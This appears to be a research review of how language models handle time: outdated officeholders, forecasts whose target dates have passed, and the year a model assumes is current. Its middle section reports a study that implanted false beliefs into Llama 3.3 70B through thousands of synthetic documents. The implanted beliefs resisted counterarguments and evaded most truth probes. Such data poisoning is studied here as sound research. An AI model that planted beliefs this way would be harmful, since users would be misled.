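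The researchers tested four base models on 8,746 changes of officeholder between 2010 and 2024, taken from the public database Wikidata. The changes covered heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. For each change, the researchers compared a plain question ("Who is the head of state of France?") with one dated to the newer holder's term ("As of 2014, who was the head of state of France?").

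| Model | Older name favored, no date | Cases passing the filter | Conflict rate among those | Conflicts recovered by a date prefix | Conflicts flipped by the best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81% | 82% |

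A case counts as a conflict only if the "As of 2014" question already brings out the newer name. The recovery column shows how often a second dated wording, which puts "In 2014:" before the plain question, does the same. It therefore tests whether the effect survives a change of wording. It doesn't measure the share of outdated answers that a date would fix, which is much smaller. When a model favored the older name, adding a date reversed the preference in about 5% of cases for the smallest model and 14% for Llama.

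Giving the models a date also worked better than telling them to answer with "the current, most up-to-date fact", which recovered only 15% to 42% of the conflicts. One explanation, based on the mixture formula, is that people write "current" in every year, so the word does little to narrow down the year.

The older name's majority in the first column is smaller than the formula seems to predict because the newer officeholder is often not very new. For example, the set includes the change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande as French president in 2012. Hollande left office in 2017, so neither name is a correct answer to the plain question today, and mentions of both had years to accumulate in the training text. The 53% to 54% therefore doesn't measure how often these models are out of date.

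Across all cases, the rate of conflicts ranged from 7% to 24% depending on the model, and conflicts were most common for heads of state. They were hard to predict. Of the 1,287 changes that produced a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four.

To find where in the network the older name wins, Hossain and colleagues used a technique called activation patching. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers (28 or 32 in these models), each of which adjusts the numbers. Patching has three steps:

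1. Run the model on the dated question and save the numbers for the last token at one layer.
2. Run it on the undated question, but at that layer replace the last token's numbers with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the answer changes.

If a patch changes the answer, the replaced numbers carried enough information to change it. Patches in roughly the first 60% of the layers had almost no effect. Patches at the most effective layer, which was near the end in every model, switched the preference to the newer name in 72% to 85% of conflicts.

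This result is less informative than it sounds, because by the final layers the last token's numbers nearly determine the next word. Copying those numbers from a run that favors the newer name should therefore make the model favor that name again. In Llama, the best layer was the last one.

In a more telling experiment, the researchers averaged the change that a date makes to these numbers across many conflicts and added that average to the undated runs. This recovered 29% to 62% of conflicts, while a random change of the same size recovered 18% to 31%, so the direction of the change matters. But if a random change can reverse up to almost a third of the preferences, many of them must have been slight.

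The study covers only officeholders and small base models, and nobody had checked the Wikidata records by hand. The scores compare only two names. When the models wrote freely, they named the newer officeholder in at most 21% of conflicts and often gave no name, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President."

The researchers also could not reliably detect conflicts automatically. Their detector scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so for now, finding a conflict requires already knowing both answers.

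### How a year in the question reaches the answer

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied what happens inside a model when a date in the prompt does change the answer. They used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid, and the same prompt with 2020, where it is Juventus. By blocking different tokens from attending to the year, they found two routes by which it affects the answer in four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

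One way the year in a question affects the answer is by changing how the model represents the name. In the early and middle layers, the activations for "Cristiano Ronaldo" vary with the year that precedes it. When researchers patched the name's activations from one year's run into another's, the answer for the first year became more probable, the answer for the second became less probable, and answers for other years barely changed. Most of this effect was specific to the person or organization in the question, since a general "year" adjustment calculated from other names reproduced at most about a quarter of it.

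The other route bypasses the name. From the middle layers onward, information about the year reaches the last token directly, and the upper layers use it to favor one answer.

The effects of the two routes are roughly additive, and together they account for 69% to 90% of the date's influence. The model uses both routes for most questions, but the balance depends on the subject. The route through the name contributed 64% to 75% of the combined effect for questions about positions held, but only 20% to 46% for those about sports teams.

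These models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the route through the name works only if the year comes before the name. Zhao and colleagues put the year after the question and still got a large improvement, which the direct route could explain. Niwa and colleagues did not compare the two word orders. They tested only English prompts and only facts that the model answered correctly for at least two different years, so their account covers only successful recall.

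Competing answers without dates seem to coexist until late in the network. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on biographies of invented people. Some people had two biographies that contradicted each other, for example by naming different universities. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, uncertainty about the next word fell through the middle layers, then rose from layer 40 onward. In a copy trained on only one version of each biography, uncertainty kept falling.

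Pham and colleagues found no component dedicated to settling such conflicts. Their patches also worked much less well on real facts than on invented ones. In GPT-2 XL, patching the layer that worked best for invented people changed the answer 21% of the time for those people and 9% of the time for real subjects. Experiments with invented facts may therefore make these conflicts seem simpler than they are.

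### Matching the remedy to the failure

A dated question is a useful first test of whether the model learned the newer fact. If it answers "Who was the mayor in 2025?" with the successor's name, it learned the newer fact, but the older one outweighed it when the question had no date. The remedy is to give the later year more influence, either by stating the date in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model toward a target year, as Zhao and colleagues did. If the model still names the former mayor, it may not have learned the successor's name, and would then need new information from further training or from a document supplied with the question.

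But a model may have stored a fact even if it answers the dated question wrongly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that preceded it there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, yet failed to recall 25% to 33% when answering without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. The researchers chose facts that don't change over time, so these figures don't carry over to facts that do, such as who is mayor. They still suggest letting a model reason before concluding that it lacks a fact.

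Adding the newer fact to the weights can damage the older one, which is still the right answer for its own period. A model that has learned about the new mayor should still name her predecessor when asked about 2020. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method that first continues training the model on text with both facts, then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The second stage raised the model's score on older facts from 0.78 to 0.95 when the question stated the period. Methods that directly replace a fact in the weights reached at most 0.30.

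Supplying a document avoids that problem, but the model may still answer from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that the more often the subject of a fact appears in the training data, the more likely a model is to stick with its memorized answer when the prompt contradicts it. The 900 documents that make the former mayor the default answer may also make the model less likely to change that answer when given one new article.

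## What a model learns from predictions that have since come true or failed

The documents that named the former mayor were correct when they were written, while the articles that gave 2024 as the bridge's opening date were correct only about the city's plans. A model that learned from those articles can present the old plan as still pending, or it can make the forecast-to-fact error and state that the bridge opened in 2024.

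Models probably do both, but the evidence is indirect. Experiments show that models often overlook words like "might" in their input, tend to write about future events in the past tense, and retain false claims that enough training documents repeat. None of these experiments tests what models learn from real forecasts whose target dates have passed.

### What the training objective rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting "2024" in a 2021 announcement of a bridge's opening date, even though the bridge didn't open that year. It also rewards the model for predicting the text of the 2023 notice that postponed the opening. The loss doesn't compare the two documents, so training on the notice doesn't label the earlier forecast as failed. Because developers shuffle the training text, the model may even be trained on the postponement first.

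This would do little harm if the model learned the two phrasings separately, so that "will open in" led to 2024 and "opened in" led only to years from reports of real openings. But connecting them can lower the loss. Suppose cities announce opening dates for 100 bridges, of which 60 open on time, 20 open late and 20 never open. Later articles say "the bridge, which opened in" about the 80 bridges that opened. For 60 of those 80, or 75%, the next word is the announced year.

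A model that has seen only the announcements should therefore give the announced year a probability of 0.75 after that phrase. If it spreads the rest evenly over nine other years, its average loss on the word is 1.11. A model that gives all ten years equal probability, whatever was announced, has a loss of 2.30. Pretraining therefore rewards using forecasts as evidence of what happened.

In this example, forecasts also look more reliable than they are. Only 60% of the bridges opened on time, but the 20 that were never built don't affect how the model completes "which opened in", because nobody writes that about a bridge that doesn't exist.

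### Why predictions can outnumber outcomes

When a bridge is announced in 2021 with a 2024 opening date, there is usually a press release, which newspapers, trade sites and the contractor's own website copy. For the next three years, any article that mentions the bridge in passing is likely to repeat the 2024 date. If the project is cancelled, there may be only one article about it, and a quiet delay may go unreported because nobody has to announce that the bridge didn't open on time.

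These are reasons to expect an imbalance, but they don't measure one, and the balance must differ between a local bridge and a general election. Any imbalance should affect the model's answers. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found that the link between how often a fact appears in the training data and how well a model recalls it grew stronger as training went on.

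The table gives four invented versions of the bridge's coverage up to the end of 2025. In each, 400 documents announce a 2024 opening.

| Coverage | Reports of the delay to 2026 | Other later text | Answer this favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delay gets little attention | 20 | none | "It is due to open in 2024." |
| The delay becomes a scandal | 600 | none | "It is due to open in 2026." |
| Directories copy the planned date | 20 | 60 entries reading "Bridge, 400 m, opened 2024" | "It opened in 2024." |
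| Travel writers cover the ferry | 20 | 500 articles with no bridge in them | "Take the ferry." |

In the first row, 95% of the documents that give a future opening date give 2024. In the second, 60% give 2026, which was the correct plan when the data ended.

The wording of the question also determines which documents are relevant. "When will the bridge open?" resembles the text of the announcements, while "Can I drive across the river?" resembles the travel articles. "When did the bridge open?" is the riskiest wording because it presupposes an opening, and three of the four rows contain no sentence about one.

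A simple formula shows what is at stake in that last question. Call F the number of documents that forecast a 2024 opening and R the number that make clear it didn't happen. Let λ (lambda) be the weight of one forecast relative to one report when the model answers a question about the past. Then the forecasts' share of the total weight is

share for "2024" = λF / (λF + R)

This works like the earlier mixture of years, except that a document's weight depends on its grammar instead of its date. If the model keeps forecasts and reports fully apart, λ is 0 and the 400 announcements don't count. If it treats them alike, λ is 1. With 20 reports of the delay, the share for "2024" is 50% when λ is 0.05, 80% when it is 0.2 and 95% when it is 1. If nobody reports the delay, R is 0 and the announcements get all the weight at any λ above zero. The formula leaves out the possibility that the model declines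 to answer, but it shows that even a small λ can matter when there are many forecasts.

### How a sentence shows that it is a prediction

English has many ways to mark a prediction. The simplest is the future tense, as in "the bridge will open". Modal verbs such as "may" and "should" weaken the claim, and a stated probability ("a 70% chance of opening in 2024") specifies how likely the event is. "Is expected to open" reports an expectation without naming who holds it. "The mayor said the bridge would open in 2024" names the source and, unlike the others, stays true even if the bridge doesn't open that year, because it is a claim about what the mayor said.

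Linguists group these devices by what they express. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) uses a scheme that separates evidence (how the speaker knows something) from commitment (how sure the speaker is). Naming the mayor supplies evidence, while "may" lowers the commitment. Neither shows whether the outcome is known by now, and the reader needs the writing date for that.

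Some forms of writing barely mark predictions. A timetable may use the present tense, as in "The bridge opens in 2024", and a list of local projects may have no verb, as in "Bridge, 400 m, 2024". Old projections lose their marking especially easily, because the word "projected" often appears only in the title of the table. A copied row such as "2024: 52,000 residents" looks exactly like a census count. In such cases, a model could tell whether the text gives a forecast or an outcome only from other documents.

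### Choosing and reading the marks

Even when a text keeps the words that mark how certain a claim is, a model still has to interpret them correctly. Li and colleagues tested whether eight open models from the Llama and Qwen families could choose correctly between "must" and "may". They wrote 150 stories, each with a "must" and a "may" version, and asked the models to pick the word in three formats. In a typical story, someone hides a toy in one of three boxes. The toy "must" be in the blue box if the story rules out the red and green ones, but "may" be there if it rules out only the red one.

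The four models with 7 to 8 billion weights chose correctly 51% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The four with 70 to 72 billion reached 80% to 95%. In a similar task from earlier research, adults scored 97% to 100%.

The smallest Qwen2 model had an accuracy of 51.2% but got both versions of a story right only 2.4% of the time. With two possible answers, that means it chose the same word for both versions in about 98% of cases, regardless of the evidence. All the model families did better on "must" than on "may", so their mistakes tended to turn a possibility into a certainty, as happens when a model treats a forecast as a fact.

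A second experiment used 30 stories in which one character moves an object without another character knowing. The models had to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt" in eight statements about each story. Accuracy was 36% to 57% for the small models and 61% to 73% for the large ones, and no model got all eight statements right in more than 5.6% of cases. The models did much better on statements about facts than on those about what a character believed.

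Both experiments tested whether a model can pick a suitable word for the evidence it is given. Neither involved predictions about future events, despite the word "forecast" in the title. The models also date from 2024, and the large gap in performance between model sizes suggests that newer ones would do better.

*LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) tested reading comprehension with 50 simple facts, replacing the real names with invented ones so that models could not answer from memory. For example, a model read "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights" and was asked "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral all answered almost perfectly.

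The researchers then changed the statement to "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights", or made it part of a conditional sentence. The text no longer settled the question, and the models had been told to reply "None" in such cases. Every model's scores dropped sharply, especially on statements with modal verbs like "might". In 95% of ChatGPT's errors on the altered statements, which also included negated ones, the model had answered as if the statement were a plain fact.

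The test is strict, since a person might reasonably reply "women's rights, perhaps". In tests with real names, models missed the hedge more often when the hedged statement agreed with what they had already learned. A model that has learned to link the bridge with 2024 may therefore be especially likely to overlook "might" in a new article that mentions the same year. Models did better when told to rely only on the text, and most also did better when asked to check whether the text supported their answer, but hypothetical statements remained harder than plain ones.

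Repetition within a prompt can also mislead a model. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting tables, one from an invented civil registry and others from social media users. Sometimes the same user's table appeared twice, which swayed the models toward that user's claims. Instructing Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition weakened the effect but did not remove it. Two copies of one press release in a prompt might similarly influence a model more than a single copy would.

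All of this concerns text in the prompt, which a model reads once and does not store. During training, the model must learn to predict the word "might", along with whatever follows it, across many documents. What it retains could be better or worse than what it picks up from a single reading, so we can't use Basmov and colleagues' error rates in place of λ.

### A sense of what is possible

A model might also keep track of possibility internally without showing it in its answers. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for such a signal using sentences about events that were probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday). Their method has four steps:

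1. Run a model on two sentences from different categories, and save its internal numbers at the final full stop.
2. Subtract one set of numbers from the other.
3. Average the differences over many such pairs. The result is a direction in the model's internal space.
4. For a new pair of sentences, see which one lies further along that direction.

In models with at least 2 billion weights, this method sorted new pairs at least as well as comparing sentence probabilities did, and sometimes far better. The information can be in the network even when sentence probabilities don't reflect it, which helps explain why *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

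But it would not catch a stale forecast. "The bridge opened in 2024" describes an ordinary event, so it would count as probable whether or not this bridge had opened. The four categories did not include the relevant one, "planned, but not known to have happened". If models represent that category, the same method could find it using pairs such as "The city plans to open the bridge" and "The city has opened the bridge".

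### What repetition in training can do

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly a model holds false claims it learned from documents, a question the studies of reading leave open. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents of around 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

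Some of the claims were absurd, such as a new law of gravity. Others were plausible news from just before or after the end of the model's training data, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, or Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.

The researchers define "belief" by a model's behavior and its internal numbers. The plausible claims passed most of their tests. The model used them in related tasks, and its answers stayed consistent with them through four turns of counterarguments from another model. The answers also stayed consistent when the prompt included a warning that the model had just been trained on something false and an instruction to answer from common sense. In a separate test with six claims and a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

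When the researchers instead put the same false claims in the system prompt, the model used them in its answers but often abandoned them under pressure. A false date that a model learned in training may therefore be much harder to correct than one it has just read.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to tell true statements from false ones. For most of the claims, an ordinary probe classified the false version as true and the real fact as false. A stricter probe, built to distinguish implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, detected most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. These claims about events most resemble failed forecasts, because they describe ordinary events that could easily have happened.

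The model usually learned the false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, a smaller set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large set. Paraphrases of one text were enough to change the model's direct answers, but only varied documents changed its reasoning about related matters. By analogy, a press release that hundreds of sites copy might make a model answer "2024" without changing its reasoning about traffic or ferry fares.

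Still, the experiment does not show that models learn forecasts as facts. Its documents presented their claims as true, agreed with one another and included no corrections. Real forecasts contain "will" or "may", and some later text contradicts them. The document counts don't transfer to pretraining either, since Slocum and colleagues trained a finished model on text concentrated on one claim. The experiment does establish that once a model has learned a plausible false claim, its own scrutiny is a poor safeguard.

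The source of a claim may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. Slocum and colleagues varied whether the people and institutions in their documents were well known, invented or absent, and saw little effect. In *Formality is Favored*, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA 2 on two contradictory biographies of each of 1,000 invented people, with five documents for each version. The model favored the version in newspaper style over the one in social media style 61% of the time, and over the one in novel style 64% of the time. A Pythia model favored newspaper style over social media style 77% of the time.

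The disagreement may have arisen because the biographies competed with each other in training, while the documents about each implanted claim did not. A real forecast does compete with its correction, so if an official announcement appears in the press and its cancellation only in a forum thread, the difference in style would favor the announcement.

Li and colleagues also found that models can learn which sources to favor. They invented newspapers and made some of them agree with most other documents about one group of people. The model then tended to favor those newspapers' claims about other people, for whom it had no other evidence. If official announcements usually agree with later reports, a model might also learn to favor them, even those that turn out wrong.

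### When later reports correct the record

One could object that this worry is overblown because later text eventually records what happened. The Tokyo Olympics, planned for 2020, took place in 2021. Reports of the results, athletes' biographies and encyclopedia articles all reflect the later date, and they surely outnumber the forecasts. Journalists also often repeat the old date when they report a delay ("originally due to open in 2024"), which ties the correction to the forecast.

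For prominent events the objection is right, because R is far larger than λF. The objection also becomes stronger the longer the training data continue past the target date, because text about an event builds up over years. Even without a correction, an old forecast can be a good guess. If most bridges open on time, a model that answers that a particular bridge did will usually be right, though it should present its answer as an assumption.

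The objection is weakest for predicted events that did not happen. People write almost nothing about a bridge that was never built, whereas one that opens appears in traffic reports and reviews for as long as it stands. A project can also change its name, so that later reports never use the name in the forecast. If the target date falls in the last months of the training data, there may be too few reports to matter.

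A person who has seen no news of a planned bridge being finished might infer that it wasn't, since its completion would have been reported. Pretraining doesn't directly reward this inference, because the loss covers only text that exists. A model could still make the inference while reasoning about an answer, but it may not do so reliably.

Slocum and colleagues' results contain a hint of the opposite tendency. Before any extra training, their model often gave answers that fit the false versions of events after its cutoff. In several of these false versions, a surprising real event, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, had not happened. The researchers attributed the model's answers to how surprising the real events were. Without an announcement, the model apparently assumed that nothing had changed. The forecast-to-fact error requires an announcement, so a test has to compare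 announced events with unannounced ones.

### Testing real forecasts

In the closest thing to a direct test, van Adrichem and colleagues gave six models 29 opening phrases about events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. They compared how likely each model was to continue in the past tense with how likely it was to continue in the present or future. A model whose predictions reflected when each event was due should have been less likely to use the past tense for events near or after the end of its training data.

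The models mostly used the past tense, even for future events, and this tendency was stronger in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Models that lose track of whether an event has happened would be expected to produce this result. But "During the Olympics, there" is also a typical opening for a sentence about the past, so the models may have been responding to the phrase rather than the event. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it used so few phrases and didn't compare plans that succeeded with plans that failed.

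A better test would start with real forecasts in a training set that anyone can search, such as OLMo's. Researchers would collect three groups of announced events: those that happened on schedule, those that were late or cancelled before the data ended, and those whose target date was still ahead when the data ended. They would match the groups by type of event, how far ahead the event was announced, how strongly the forecast was worded, and how many documents contain it. They would also count the documents that report each event's outcome.

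They would then ask a model about each event in several ways, because "When did it open?" invites an error that "Has it opened?" may not. For a base model, they could compare the probabilities of "The bridge opened in 2024" and "The bridge was due to open in 2024". *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), which studies answering as of an earlier date, has a suitable scoring rule. The rule accepts a statement that an event was scheduled or expected, if people could have known that at the time, but rejects one that the event had already happened.

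The main result would be how often the model describes a failed event as having taken place. The baseline would be how often it uses the past tense for events that are still in the future, whose outcomes could not have been in its training data. The researchers would need about 200 events in each group to reliably detect a difference between 10% and 20%.

Even careful matching can't make failed projects identical to successful ones, since a failed bridge may have attracted a scandal or looked doubtful from the start. A second part of the experiment would therefore use invented projects and decide at random which of them fail. It could follow the approach of *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which trained several language models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia, counted how often each fact appeared and saved copies of the models throughout training.

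For the invented projects, researchers would vary four things independently:

- the wording of the forecast ("will open", "may open", "is expected to open", "the mayor said it would open"), with "opened" for comparison
- the number of documents that contain it, from 1 to 1,000
- the number of documents that correct it, from none to 100
- whether each document begins with its date

Researchers could use the answers to estimate λ separately for each wording. Values near 0 for every wording would mean that forecasts rarely turn into facts, and that the main danger is a model presenting old plans as still open. A value near 1 for "is expected to" but not for "may" would mean that models keep strong hedges and lose weak ones. Comparing the saved copies would show whether a correction late in training undoes the effect of many earlier forecasts or counts as only one document against them.

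The result would depend heavily on model size. Small models did little better than chance at choosing between "may" and "must", and Lepori and colleagues' directions worked poorly in models with fewer than 2 billion weights. An experiment on tiny models alone could therefore find a large forecast-to-fact error that bigger models do not make. The researchers would need to repeat it at several sizes before drawing conclusions about the models people use.

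## Which year a model takes to be the present

A model can recognize that "The bridge will open in 2024" is out of date only if it takes the present to be later than 2024. A forecast is open until its target date and settled afterward, so a model with the wrong present will misread every forecast whose target date lies between the assumed date and the real one.

Suppose a user asks in December 2026 about a bridge that was due to open that year. A model that treats 2025 as the present may write that the bridge "opens next year", which the user will take to mean 2027. If the model treats late 2026 as the present, it can at least answer that the bridge was due to open by now.

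A model's assumed present is harder to identify, and a model may have more than one. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University measured it in two ways, and the results behave quite differently.

### The year implied by verb tense

After "In 1960 there", a language model will usually write "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there", it will usually write "will". Somewhere in between, the preferred tense changes. To find that point, the researchers added up the probabilities of five possible next words for each year y:

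past(y) = P(was) + P(were)

future(y) = P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

The associative current year is the first year for which past(y) is smaller than future(y). The present tense counts toward future(y) because "In 2025 there is" can continue with "an election scheduled". Averaged over the years 1950 to 2050, the five words took up more than 90% of the probability in every model tested, so the measure leaves out little of it.

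The researchers tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 20 billion weights, whose training data ended between September 2020 and December 2023. The associative year matched the year in which the data ended for four models, missed it by one year for seven, and missed it by two years for the other two. The average error was 0.85 years. In eight of the nine misses, the associative year was too early, as one would expect if the data include little text from their last months.

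Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2023 May there") reduced the average error to about nine months. More than half of that error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, which didn't switch tense until January 2029. The other twelve were off by less than five months on average. The thirteen models aren't fully independent tests, since five share a cutoff date and three are closely related Llama models. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues, whose estimates are skewed early by old copies of web pages, missed the same cutoffs by 2.7 years on average.

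The switch in tense also appeared with six other prompts, including "In the magic show in 2015, there magically". Another check put the verb before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2015" and "The mood is celebratory in 2015". Both versions became more probable as the year approached the end of the data, then dropped sharply. Since the past-tense version dropped too, this check probably reflects how often the training text mentions each year more than which tense it uses for that year.

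### How old forecasts hold the associative year back

The developers of OLMo 2 pretrained the models in two stages, first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. The associative year rose from 2021 in the first stage to 2023 in the second for the 1B model (1 billion weights), and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7B model. It stayed fairly stable within each stage, which suggests that the rise came from the change in text rather than from the extra training.

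Van Adrichem and colleagues then counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of the two collections. Applying the same definition to these counts gave 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second. A looser count, which included years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence, gave 2017 and 2023. Simple counting therefore produces the same jump as the trained models.

How often each tense follows a year in the training data depends on when people wrote about that year. Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2023 and contains 900 sentences beginning "In 2022 there". Of these, 500 were written in 2022 or earlier and continue with "will be" or "are", and 400 were written in 2023 and continue with "were". The present and future forms outnumber the past, so the model treats 2022 as not yet over, although its data runs a full year past it. Another 400 sentences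 with "were", written in 2024, would put the past tense ahead by 800 to 500.

In this simplified picture, every forecast about 2022 adds to the count of future-tense references to that year, whether or not the forecast came true. The more forecasts there are about a year, the longer a model takes to treat that year as past. This would also help explain why most of the wrong guesses were too early.

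The researchers found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's internal numbers for the year's last token that carries most of this information. Patching in the value from a prompt about another year changed the tense to match that year, while patching a randomly chosen direction had no such effect. In some early layers, the patch worked more than 90% of the time even when the patched value came from a number in an arithmetic problem, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is".

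So the model seems to associate the digits of a year directly with a tense, much as it associates a country with its capital. If so, it may never compare the year in the sentence with a stored date for today, and a new date in the prompt would have no stored date to overwrite.

### The year a model states

The other measure, the declarative current year, is the average of the years a model gives when asked for the current year in ten prompts, rounded to a whole year. Base models got text to continue, such as "Today, the year is", while instruction-tuned models got questions, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

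After pretraining, OLMo2-1B's answers for the current year averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model assigned them a probability of only about 6%. After instruction tuning, it answered 2023 for every prompt that produced a year, with an average probability of 60%. The most common year in the instruction examples was also 2023, while it was 2008 in one of the two pretraining collections and 2010 in the other.

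To find out whether the model learned the year from the examples or only learned to answer questions, the researchers repeated the instruction tuning with altered examples. In one version they deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the set. The model still gave the same year each time, but the year was now 2021, with a probability of 19%. In eight other versions they shifted all the years by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The model's answer shifted by the same amount, to within a year. Evidently, practice in answering questions makes the model's answer consistent, and the years in the examples determine which year it gives.

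Both measures give 2023 for the finished OLMo2-1B, but experiments on OLMo2-7B suggest that they don't reflect a single idea of the present. When the researchers switched off parts of OLMo2-7B as it answered four versions of the date question, different parts mattered for different wordings, and the most influential position was often the first token of the prompt, whatever that token was. The choice of tense, however, consistently depended on the tokens of the year.

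### Attempts to change both years

If the two measures drew on one stored date, changing it would change both. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with versions of OLMo2-1B.

The first experiment varied the system prompt, setting "The current year is" to each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When a model's instruction examples had included a similar line, its stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched in only 1.7%. Without such lines in the examples, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The associative year always fell in the range 2019 to 2030. The 1.7% amounts to six matches, all within that twelve-year range, so some may be coincidences.

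They also tested the models with year-shifted instruction examples and tried weight editing, which directly alters selected weights to replace something the model has learned. One kind of edit targeted the phrase "The current year is", and another targeted the links between years and tenses. Each table cell shows the stated year before the slash and the associative year after it.

| Target | System prompt | Year-shifted fine-tuning | Edit of the stated year | Edit of year and tense |
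|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
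| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

With a target of 2029, the prompt produced 2029 on both measures. That may be luck, because a target of 2041 produced an associative year of 2024 and a target of 2058 produced 2030.

Fine-tuning looks better for moderate shifts into the future, where the associative year reached 2040 and 2050, but those figures overstate its success. The researchers also scored how well each model's tenses fit the target over the whole range of years, and the models aimed at 2041 and 2058 did worse than a model would if it always gave both tenses equal odds. Their tenses switched at about the right year but were badly wrong elsewhere.

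Each weight edit was effective at changing the year it targeted and barely changed the other. Each edited copy received only one of the two edits, so the results don't rule out that applying both would change both years.

Prompting also failed in other models, including larger ones. In Qwen3.5-9B, the stated year followed the prompt for all 351 targets, but the associative year did so for only 1.1% of them. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model tested, also stated every target correctly, and its tense matched the target for 53.3%, the highest share of any model. Results didn't improve steadily with size, however, and in the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 the tense followed the prompt more often (39.9%) than the stated year did (23.1%).

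### The right date and the wrong tense

A model can have "December 2026" in its system prompt, repeat it correctly when asked, and still write "In 2026 there will be a new bridge". Asking the model for the date would not reveal the problem. Tense matters in forecasts because it is often the reader's only sign that an event is still to come.

It is unknown how often large commercial assistants do this. The models in the study had at most 27 billion weights, and the test covers one word after a fixed phrase. Assistants write whole answers, often after reasoning in which they can compare dates explicitly. Most of the 351 targets were also decades or centuries away, while an assistant usually needs to move its assumed present forward by a year or two. The study's test with named events gave no clear sign that the associative year controls how a model treats particular events.

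Anecdotal reports from users of commercial models suggest that the models default to a year that is too early. In May 2025, a programmer complained on the forum of the code editor Cursor that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its web searches (*Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?*, 2025), although Anthropic gives March 2025 as the end of that model's training data. Telling the model the date seemed to help. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users similarly reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 kept giving the wrong year in a developer tool but gave the right date in Google's own app.

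The assumed date can also vary with the question, as the mixture of years would suggest. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100% when asked whether the people ruling Germany "on the 7th of December" were Nazis, but only 20% when the date was the 12th. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor was on December 7, 1941, so the day alone may have been enough to suggest that year, though the post acknowledges that simpler pattern-matching could be responsible. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, gave about 50% for both days.

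### Estimating the date without a clock

A model that gets no date can still make a reasonable guess. Nobody can question it before its release, and people go on using it until the developer withdraws it. If they use it evenly over that period, the average question arrives halfway through:

expected date = C + D + S/2

Here C is the end of the training data, D is the delay before release, and S is the time in service.

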